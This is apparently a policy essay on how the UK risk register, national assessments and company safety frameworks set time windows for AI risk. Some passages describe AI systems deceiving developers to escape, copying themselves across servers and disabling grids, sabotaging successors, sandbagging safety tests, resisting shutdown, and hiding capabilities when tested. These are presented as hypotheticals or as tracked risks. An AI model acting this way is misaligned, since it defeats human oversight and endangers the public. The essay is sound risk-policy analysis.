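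Sources disagree on whether AI had appeared in the register before 2023. The Cabinet Office listed AI, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, as an example of chronic risks from earlier registers, but Tech Monitor reported at the time that AI had never featured in the register before. If Tech Monitor was right, AI first appeared in the section on risks that the government had stopped scoring there, without ever having had a scored entry itself.

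In 2023, the Cabinet Office recognised that AI has implications for both acute and chronic risks. Its examples were an increase in misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness, neither of which would require an emergency response.

The UK Government took about two years to replace the chronic entries, publishing its *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025. The document lists 26 risks under seven themes. Its AI chapter focuses on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. A diagram links AI to some of the register's acute risks and includes the possibility that frontier AI may help people design biological weapons. The chapter does not cover loss of control, in which AI systems escape human oversight.

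The chapter divides the future into "short-term trajectories" and "longer-term uncertainties" without saying how many years either covers. In the short term, the government expects AI-made disinformation to increase mistrust, and easier access to models to help less sophisticated criminals. The longer-term uncertainties are the scale of job losses and the possibility of an AI arms race. Definite periods appear only in general advice to organisations to imagine how a scenario might develop from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond.

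The UK Government doesn't give likelihoods for chronic risks. It argues that these risks are too systemic and enduring for its usual probabilistic assessment to work well, so officials used scenarios and workshops. This caution is understandable, since nobody has shown that people can accurately forecast AI catastrophe decades ahead. But without numbers, a minister can't compare the risk from AI with that of a pandemic or tell whether the danger grew between editions. Even a wide probability range, with the reasons for it, would be more useful than the label "longer-term".

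Responsibility is also much vaguer than for acute risks. Every risk in the register has a lead department, which must assess it and ensure that response and recovery plans exist, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The AI chapter describes useful work by several bodies, including the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced systems, but assigns the risk to nobody. The government also warns that the mitigations it lists may not be current policy.

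The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as mid-2029. It updates the register more often, and published a new one in 2026, only a year after the last. The government gives malicious threats a short window because they change quickly, yet it has put AI, one of the fastest-changing risks, in the analysis. The AI chapter reports that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. At that rate, it would double at least 12 times in the four years to mid-2029.

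In February 2026, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include scenarios in which AI escapes human control. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), he didn't say yes or no, but said that the 2025 register mentions AI as a chronic risk, that the Chronic Risks Analysis covers it, and that a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology includes loss-of-control scenarios. He didn't give the time window of the department's register or any likelihoods, so the reply doesn't show how seriously the department rates the danger.

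The next edition, published in July 2026, still classed AI as a chronic risk. It added seven risks, including interference in democracy, a cyber attack on water infrastructure and a "digital resilience failure" like the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. The trade publication Defence Online (2026) links the update to AI's role in making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common, but AI is at most a contributor to the new risks. The government also removed disruption to Russian gas supplies because the UK no longer depends on them.

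AI can now influence the register less visibly, because departments must show at each update how chronic risks such as AI worsen the acute risks they are responsible for. This is an improvement, but the wide probability bands could hide much of the effect. If AI raised the chance of ten different emergencies from 10% to 15% each, all ten would stay in the 5–25% band and no score would change, even though the expected number of emergencies would rise from 1 to 1.5.

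Some AI dangers also fit within the shortest window. The headline of *Cyber chief* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, the same period the register uses for cyber attacks. A planner who reads about such attacks under "cyber" is still paying attention to an AI risk.

In October 2026, the government started to treat AI incidents as possible emergencies in their own right. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The government is also considering how to identify near misses and whether a cyber security bill should protect hospitals and utilities against loss of control. It warned that a major incident with AI agents could happen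 faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. This describes an acute risk, although the government had again called AI a chronic risk three months earlier.

### A list that planners can use

In 2021, two years before the register's overhaul, a House of Lords inquiry complained that the system neglected very unlikely but extremely damaging events. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has argued that the government should look much further ahead. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that the Lords inquiry informed its review of the method and that the Royal Academy of Engineering provided outside scrutiny.

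The review gave these critics part of what they wanted by lengthening a time window. But the government removed chronic risks at the same time, which excluded the risks for which a longer window matters most, such as dangers that grow as AI improves.

The government's defence is that the register is for people such as emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations, who need to know what could happen and what they would have to do about it. A fire chief can prepare for a flood but can do nothing about how an AI model is trained, and would gain little from reading about it. Chronic risks need changes in policy, and the Cabinet Office thinks they also need a separate process for identifying and managing them.

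Officials also plan for consequences more than for causes. Stockpiles, backup generators and plans for mass casualties are useful whether a storm, a foreign state or an AI system caused the damage. On this view, the register only needs to contain a representative range of emergencies. That argument works well for an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, since the register already includes a national power cut.

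Lengthening the window for every risk would also make the likelihood bands less useful. The disease X scenario has a 5–25% chance over five years. At the same rate, its chance over 25 years would be 23–76%, mostly in the top band. Many other familiar emergencies would also fall in that band, and the grid would no longer help readers tell them apart. A 25-year register would need different bands or a different measure, such as the expected number of events.

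It is harder to tell whether the government prepares for the risks it removes from the register. The National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (July 2026) records that several witnesses complained that the UK's systems are "response and recovery-heavy but planning and preparedness-light". The security minister, Angela Eagle, defended giving each risk to a lead department. She argued that the people who know a sector best should plan for its emergencies, and that a single agency would lack their specialist knowledge. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of civil contingencies, added that after Covid the Cabinet Office had taken on shared responsibility for the largest emergencies.

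Their argument is persuasive for risks that have a lead department. The AI chapter of the Chronic Risks Analysis doesn't name one, so the system's main strength may not extend to AI. Losing a lead department and a regular deadline probably matters more than losing a place on the risk matrix.

Listing a risk in the register doesn't guarantee good preparation either. The government had long listed a pandemic as one of the most serious risks to the UK, but based its worst case on an illness like influenza. Covid was different enough that the government has since made the scenario more general. If officials had added an AI scenario in 2023, they might well have described a chatbot spreading false information, then had to rewrite it three years later to cover AI agents.

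### A sudden AI catastrophe with no precedent

If an AI agent escaped from a company's test environment, copied itself to servers in several countries and, over one weekend, disabled payment systems and parts of the power grid, the event would be acute by the UK Government's definition, because it would be discrete and need an emergency response. The government nevertheless lists AI as a chronic risk, because it has classified the technology as a whole. Like climate change, AI can cause both slow damage and sudden disasters. The government lists heatwaves and floods separately from climate change in the register, and it could list sudden AI disasters separately too.

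A department scoring the weekend scenario would first have to decide whether it was malicious. The window would be two years if a criminal released the agent on purpose, and five years if the agent escaped by accident. If the agent deceived its developers in order to escape, neither method fits well. To choose a window, officials would have to decide whether an AI system can have intent in the sense they use for terrorists.

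The probability would be very uncertain, but perhaps not too uncertain for the register to include. Over five years, the yearly rates implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel for an AI catastrophe before 2030 come to 1.1% with rapid progress, a likelihood score of 3, and 0.09% with slow progress, a score of 1. The register gives each assessment a confidence rating and draws a line through each dot to show uncertainty, so a line across three bands could accurately show this range.

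Neither a low likelihood score nor a lack of precedent would be a reason to leave AI out of the register. The government ranks a national power cut among the most significant risks to the country, even though it describes one as a "low likelihood but catastrophic level risk". The register also includes disease X, which nobody can yet identify, and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. Past pandemics give some idea of how often to expect new ones, and no such record exists for AI systems escaping control. But officials already accept expert judgement about attacks that have never happened.

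The strongest reason to treat the most extreme scenarios separately is that emergency planning might be useless against them. Backup generators would help in the weekend scenario, but much less if the agent kept changing its methods while engineers tried to restore the power, or if it interfered with responders' communications. If AI systems took over permanently, there would be no recovery to plan for. Any useful action would have to come beforehand, through policy, which is how the government says it handles chronic risks.

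So a sudden AI catastrophe would look like an acute risk when it happened but would need the kind of preparation that chronic risks get. We think it would be best to split the risk between the register and the Chronic Risks Analysis. A limited incident, such as the weekend scenario, could go in the register with a score and a lead department, because responders could practise for it. The most extreme outcomes could stay in the Chronic Risks Analysis if the government gave them a named owner, probability ranges for the next ten and thirty years, and a review at least once a year. The October announcement suggests that the government is moving towards treating limited incidents this way, at least in practice.

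### Longer windows in other countries

The United States has used a much longer window. A 2022 law required an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, and the research organisation RAND published it in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. The assessment covers only six hazards: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes.

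Canada's government did not set a fixed time window. For *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), its foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, asked more than 500 people how likely each of 35 possible disruptions was, how severe its impact would be and how soon it could happen. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked among the top ten for likelihood and impact combined.

| Assessment | Window | Treatment of AI |
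|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register, 2026 | Two or five years | No entry of its own; a factor in other risks |
| UK Chronic Risks Analysis, 2025 | Short and longer term, without dates | One of 26 risks, with no likelihood |
| Canada's *Disruptions on the Horizon*, 2024 | None fixed; respondents estimate the timing | One of 35 disruptions, in the top ten |
| RAND's assessment for the US, 2024 | 30 years | One of six hazards |

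AI is more prominent in the assessments with longer time windows, as it is in the World Economic Forum's survey, but the assessments also differ in many other ways. The US law covered global catastrophes and specifically included threats from emerging technologies, so AI was almost certain to be on the list before RAND did any analysis. Supervolcanoes are on it because of the damage an eruption would do, although the chance of one in 30 years is tiny. AI would still have been included if the law had set a two-year window for the same hazards.

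The Canadian study differs from the UK register in purpose and method. Policy Horizons Canada wanted to help officials think about surprising futures, and it could include a disruption without asking whether a fire service could respond to it. Its respondents gave opinions about short, vivid descriptions, while UK departments have to support their estimates with evidence. "Runs wild" is also a loaded phrase, and the disruption might have ranked lower with more neutral wording.

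The cause may also run in the other direction, because a government already worried about rare catastrophes has good reason to ask for a long window and to list AI whatever the window is. The two UK documents support this view. The Chronic Risks Analysis looks further ahead than the register, but its AI chapter is mostly about harms that had already begun by 2025, and it leaves out loss of control. The science department's register includes loss of control, although nothing in Jarvis's answer suggests that its window is especially long.

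A government could test how much the time window matters by having the same departments score the same AI scenario over two, five and thirty years, using a single definition of harm. The UK is well placed to do this because it already has the scenarios, the experts and a scoring method. The exercise would also show whether UK officials expect the danger from AI to grow, which is not clear from either of the country's published assessments.

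## The time windows built into AI safety frameworks and rules

AI companies put few dates in their safety frameworks. The officials who compile the UK's risk register ask whether an emergency will happen within two or five years, while AI developers assess what their current or next model can do. Developers commit to applying stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold, no matter when that happens.

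This approach still has a horizon, because a developer's assessment of a model has to hold until the next evaluation or release. A company that tests every six months is in effect forecasting that nothing dangerous will emerge for six months, even if the disasters it worries about are far in the future.

### How Anthropic's view ahead has changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for the most severe potential harms from AI, such as existential threats. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has thresholds for AI that can:

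- significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage
- replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind
- commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself

Cyber attacks have no threshold of their own. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this odd, though he understands the argument that cyber attacks may not be catastrophic enough by themselves.

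Under the sabotage threshold, a test of today's model can cover a distant harm, because the short horizon applies only to when the capability arrives. If an AI could plant a hidden flaw in its successor this year and so contribute to a disaster in 2040, Anthropic would count that ability now.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so its information could be seven months old when the next one appears. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research. For an internal model, it has 30 days to publish after concluding that the model poses such risks, which may be some time after staff began using it.

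Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy included a margin for progress between tests. The 2023 version had a three-month testing interval and a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with gains in training efficiency. The buffer was meant to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up away from the dangerous level. How long such a buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's current policy uses a ninefold scale-up a year as an example of normal progress, and at that pace a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months (ln(6)/ln(9) of a year). At double the pace, or 81-fold a year, it lasts about five months, less than the longest gap Anthropic now allows between Risk Reports.

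In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer and extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains in its online policy notes that it had finished one round of tests three days late and wanted to avoid rushed work. It also admits that its techniques couldn't give "confident buffer predictions", and that it may need them in future. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Two months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed a model to keep its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but the company now had to judge whether they were.

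A complete rewrite in February 2026 restored some dates, and Anthropic now sets goals with deadlines for its own safety work. One goal, listed in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to get better at finding "jailbreaks", or ways of tricking a model past its safeguards. Anthropic set it that month with a deadline of 1 January 2027, less than a year away, and met it in October. Anthropic distinguishes these public goals from hard commitments.

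### A threshold crossed by forecast

Anthropic's most forward-looking rule sets a threshold for AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if the company were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to accelerate it further.

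On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had crossed this threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the announcement appeared in an amended share prospectus. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both judgements can be true because the earlier one covered only that model, while the announcement covered where the company's research was heading.

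A good reason to let expectations count is that a benchmark trend reflects research that has already happened, so a company that waits for the trend will always act late. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, Zinner reports, it added that this had already happened.

Even measuring past progress is hard. In August, Anthropic put its acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR read the unredacted report and calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research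 right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues from METR's evidence that Anthropic had crossed it by early November. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate's range, roughly 1.3 to 3, is too wide to settle whether progress has doubled.

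The forecast is also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The prospectus doesn't identify the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. A forecast without a date can trigger safeguards inside the company, but nobody can score it, and a government can't use it to decide when its own preparations must be ready.

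### OpenAI's thresholds and the Astra model

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

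OpenAI has no fixed testing interval. It tests any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards don't cover, including major AI agents that only its staff use. Forecasts can lead OpenAI to act earlier. If it predicts that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it tests the model before training is finished. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, it starts on safeguards without waiting for a formal decision. But the framework doesn't require OpenAI to estimate when its models will reach any threshold, and it sets no numerical margin.

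Five other abilities are only under study, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to undermine safeguards, and to deliberately underperform on safety tests. To qualify for full tracking, a risk must be measurable and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy, so a slow harm that society could still repair doesn't qualify, however large it might become.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it thought the problem mostly needed solutions from society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that society couldn't deal with the most extreme form of persuasion even with advance warning. In May 2026, OpenAI included risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for loss of control in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit Californian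 and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Public rules seem to have led the company to address a risk again after dropping it from its voluntary framework.

The definition of Critical self-improvement includes an early warning sign, which is an AI agent better than human research scientists. It also includes a late one, which is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Three months at that speed would produce 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, so a company relying on the late sign would already have several new generations of models before it crossed its own threshold.

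The cybersecurity threshold had its first real test in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that after evaluations over the previous few days, the company could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. On 1 September, 25 days after this first public warning, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

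In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, eleven days after it realised that Astra might already have reached that level. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This would move the check from release to training and greatly shorten the interval between checks.

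### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes explicit early warning tests, with an alert threshold set below the dangerous level so that a model should trigger the alert before it can reach that level between tests. The third version, from September 2025, has capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. It takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

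The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a target of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Later versions call for regular testing instead of these specific intervals. The company can test more often, or lower the alert threshold, if progress is too fast for the existing safety margin. This is more flexible than a fixed margin, but it depends on forecasting the pace of progress correctly.

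### European and Californian rules

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer than any company framework to requiring a dated forecast. Its Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must define risk tiers and estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

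This is a timeline question about the next tier only, so a developer doesn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2050, or even the date of the tier after next. The answer can be checked within a few years, and officials can compare it with the time their own preparations will take.

The Code covers four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers also have to look for other large-scale risks, including those to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to leave a safety margin for improvements in capability after the assessment. They review their frameworks at least once a year and update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

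California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

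The definition has no time window, but its low threshold for harm makes it useful over short periods. OpenAI's framework, by comparison, covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Smaller disasters are usually more likely in any given period, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also judged. A lawmaker who wants companies to take AI catastrophe seriously this year can therefore lower the threshold instead of extending the horizon.

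SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must also send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law doesn't require them to forecast when their models will become more dangerous. Anthropic deals with the law in separate documents and doesn't use the law's definition of catastrophic risk in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

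The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February, looks at how AI might develop up to 2030. Its projections rely partly on trends in computing power, training methods and data, and there is at least some evidence about where these will be in a few years. Even so, the experts consider it plausible that progress by 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. That range is already so wide that a detailed scenario for 2050 would mostly reflect the assumptions behind it. The report supports policy discussion and doesn't trigger any safeguards, so its calendar window can complement the company thresholds.

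| Framework or rule | Regular interval | How it looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Expected progress can trigger the research threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None; new or changed deployments | Forecasts can bring forward tests and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular, with no fixed number of months | Alert thresholds below the dangerous level |
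| EU Code of Practice | 6 months for reports on top models; 12 months for frameworks | Developers estimate when they will exceed their highest tier |
| California's SB 53 | 3 months for internal-use summaries, or another schedule; 12 months for frameworks | No duty to forecast |

### When a capability arrives early

Thresholds work best when a dangerous capability arrives sooner than anyone expected, because a developer using one doesn't need to predict when the capability will arrive. OpenAI recognised the danger from Astra within days of running the tests.

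How soon a developer notices depends on how often it tests and how good the tests are. Suppose a company tests every L months, and each test has a probability q of detecting a dangerous capability that is present. If the capability appears at a random moment between tests, the average wait for the next test is L/2. Each missed detection adds another L months, and the average number of misses is (1 − q)/q. The average delay is therefore

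L/2 + L(1 − q)/q = L(1/q − 1/2)

With a test every six months and a 90% chance of detection, the average delay is about 3.7 months. Testing every three months with equally good tests would halve that delay, but if rushing cut the chance of detection to 50%, the average delay would rise to 4.5 months. Anthropic's reason for the longer interval could therefore be sound, but in this example six-month testing has the shorter average delay only if rushing cuts the chance of detection below about 58%.

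The formula is optimistic because it treats every test as a fresh chance to detect a capability. A test with a blind spot may miss the same capability each time, and a model that recognises it is being tested may hide what it can do. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best task-based research tests have saturated, meaning that models score too high on them for the results to show much about further progress. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. A company that reports frequently may still be slow to notice a failing safeguard.

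Relevant capabilities might also change suddenly with scale, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations. A sixfold margin, or one of any other size, gives little warning if a model gains a dangerous ability all at once.

### When harm builds up across many models

Thresholds work much less well against harm that builds up across many models and users, including the accumulative risks that Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes. If AI systems help criminals commit 10,000 frauds of $1 million each, the losses total $10 billion, ten times SB 53's financial threshold, but no single fraud comes close to that threshold. OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable would probably exclude many such losses too. If the frauds involved models from ten companies, each company could truthfully report that its model was responsible for only a small share.

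The frameworks handle the accumulation of *capability* better. If ten successive models were each 10% more useful to a weapon maker than the last, the final one would be about 2.6 times as useful as the starting point, yet no step would look alarming. A developer can see the whole increase by comparing each new model with a fixed baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for its novel weapons threshold.

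Nothing similar tracks total harm across the industry. Anthropic considers the risk from other developers' models in its reports, and the EU Code's broader list of risks could include effects on society, but a company can't measure from its own tests how much all AI products together have weakened trust or increased fraud. A public body with data from many companies could measure this. It could track losses per year, for example, since calendar periods seem better suited to slow harms.

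### When preparation takes years

Thresholds work worst for dangers that take years to prepare for. Suppose the hazard rate for a model reaching a dangerous level is a constant 0.2 a year, and the necessary security takes three years to build. A developer that starts building it today has about a 45% chance of finishing late, since 1 − exp(−0.2 × 3) ≈ 0.45. A developer that waits until a model reaches the threshold will finish three years late, unless it stops development until the security is ready.

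A threshold can replace a long-range forecast only if the developer is willing to stop for as long as preparation takes. OpenAI's rule for Critical models includes a halt, but only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic would delay development if it had a clear lead over its competitors in highly capable models, or if all those competitors had strong protections that it couldn't yet match. It won't commit to following its full recommendations for the industry alone, because less careful companies might then set the pace. That may be realistic, but nobody can then count on the threshold to create the missing three years.

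*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up. A release pause protects the public from misuse of those models, but it does less to prevent sabotage or runaway research, which can happen while a model is still inside the company.

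Governments and other companies also need time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which defenders can use AI to fix weaknesses before powerful attack tools become widely available. Hospitals and utilities could not have replaced insecure software in the 25 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its confirmation, so they would have needed to start earlier, based on a forecast.

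### Whether developers can avoid forecasting

The developers' best argument is that long-range forecasts are too poor to base expensive commitments on. If Anthropic had written its 2023 policy around the dates in that year's survey of researchers, it would have planned for some capabilities more than twenty years late. A threshold also adapts to the pace of progress. The company doesn't have to spend money protecting against models that don't exist if progress stalls, or wait for an official to revise a date if it accelerates. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards it will need.

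Critics respond that this leaves too little time. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz argues that a preparedness framework exists to track risks "long before they become problems". Events in 2026 support this criticism. OpenAI was rewriting its rules for Critical models when it might already have had such a model, and Anthropic admitted that it had noticed past acceleration only afterwards.

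Earlier thresholds can give developers some time to prepare. OpenAI treats its High level for self-improvement as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the security and safety research it will need at the Critical level. Anthropic also suggests that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements might make sense for automated research. But a milestone gives enough warning only if the next level is far enough away, and the time between them shrinks as progress speeds up. A developer has to estimate that time to know whether a two-year project should start at the first milestone or before it.

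Avoiding forecasts altogether is therefore unrealistic, but developers mostly need forecasts of one to three years, not thirty. The AI Digest's survey suggests that forecasts one year ahead can be fairly accurate, at least for benchmark scores. Developers know more about their next models than outsiders do, but they have commercial reasons to present a convenient date. If the EU's AI Office published developers' estimates after the models appeared, anyone could check how much warning the companies had been able to give.
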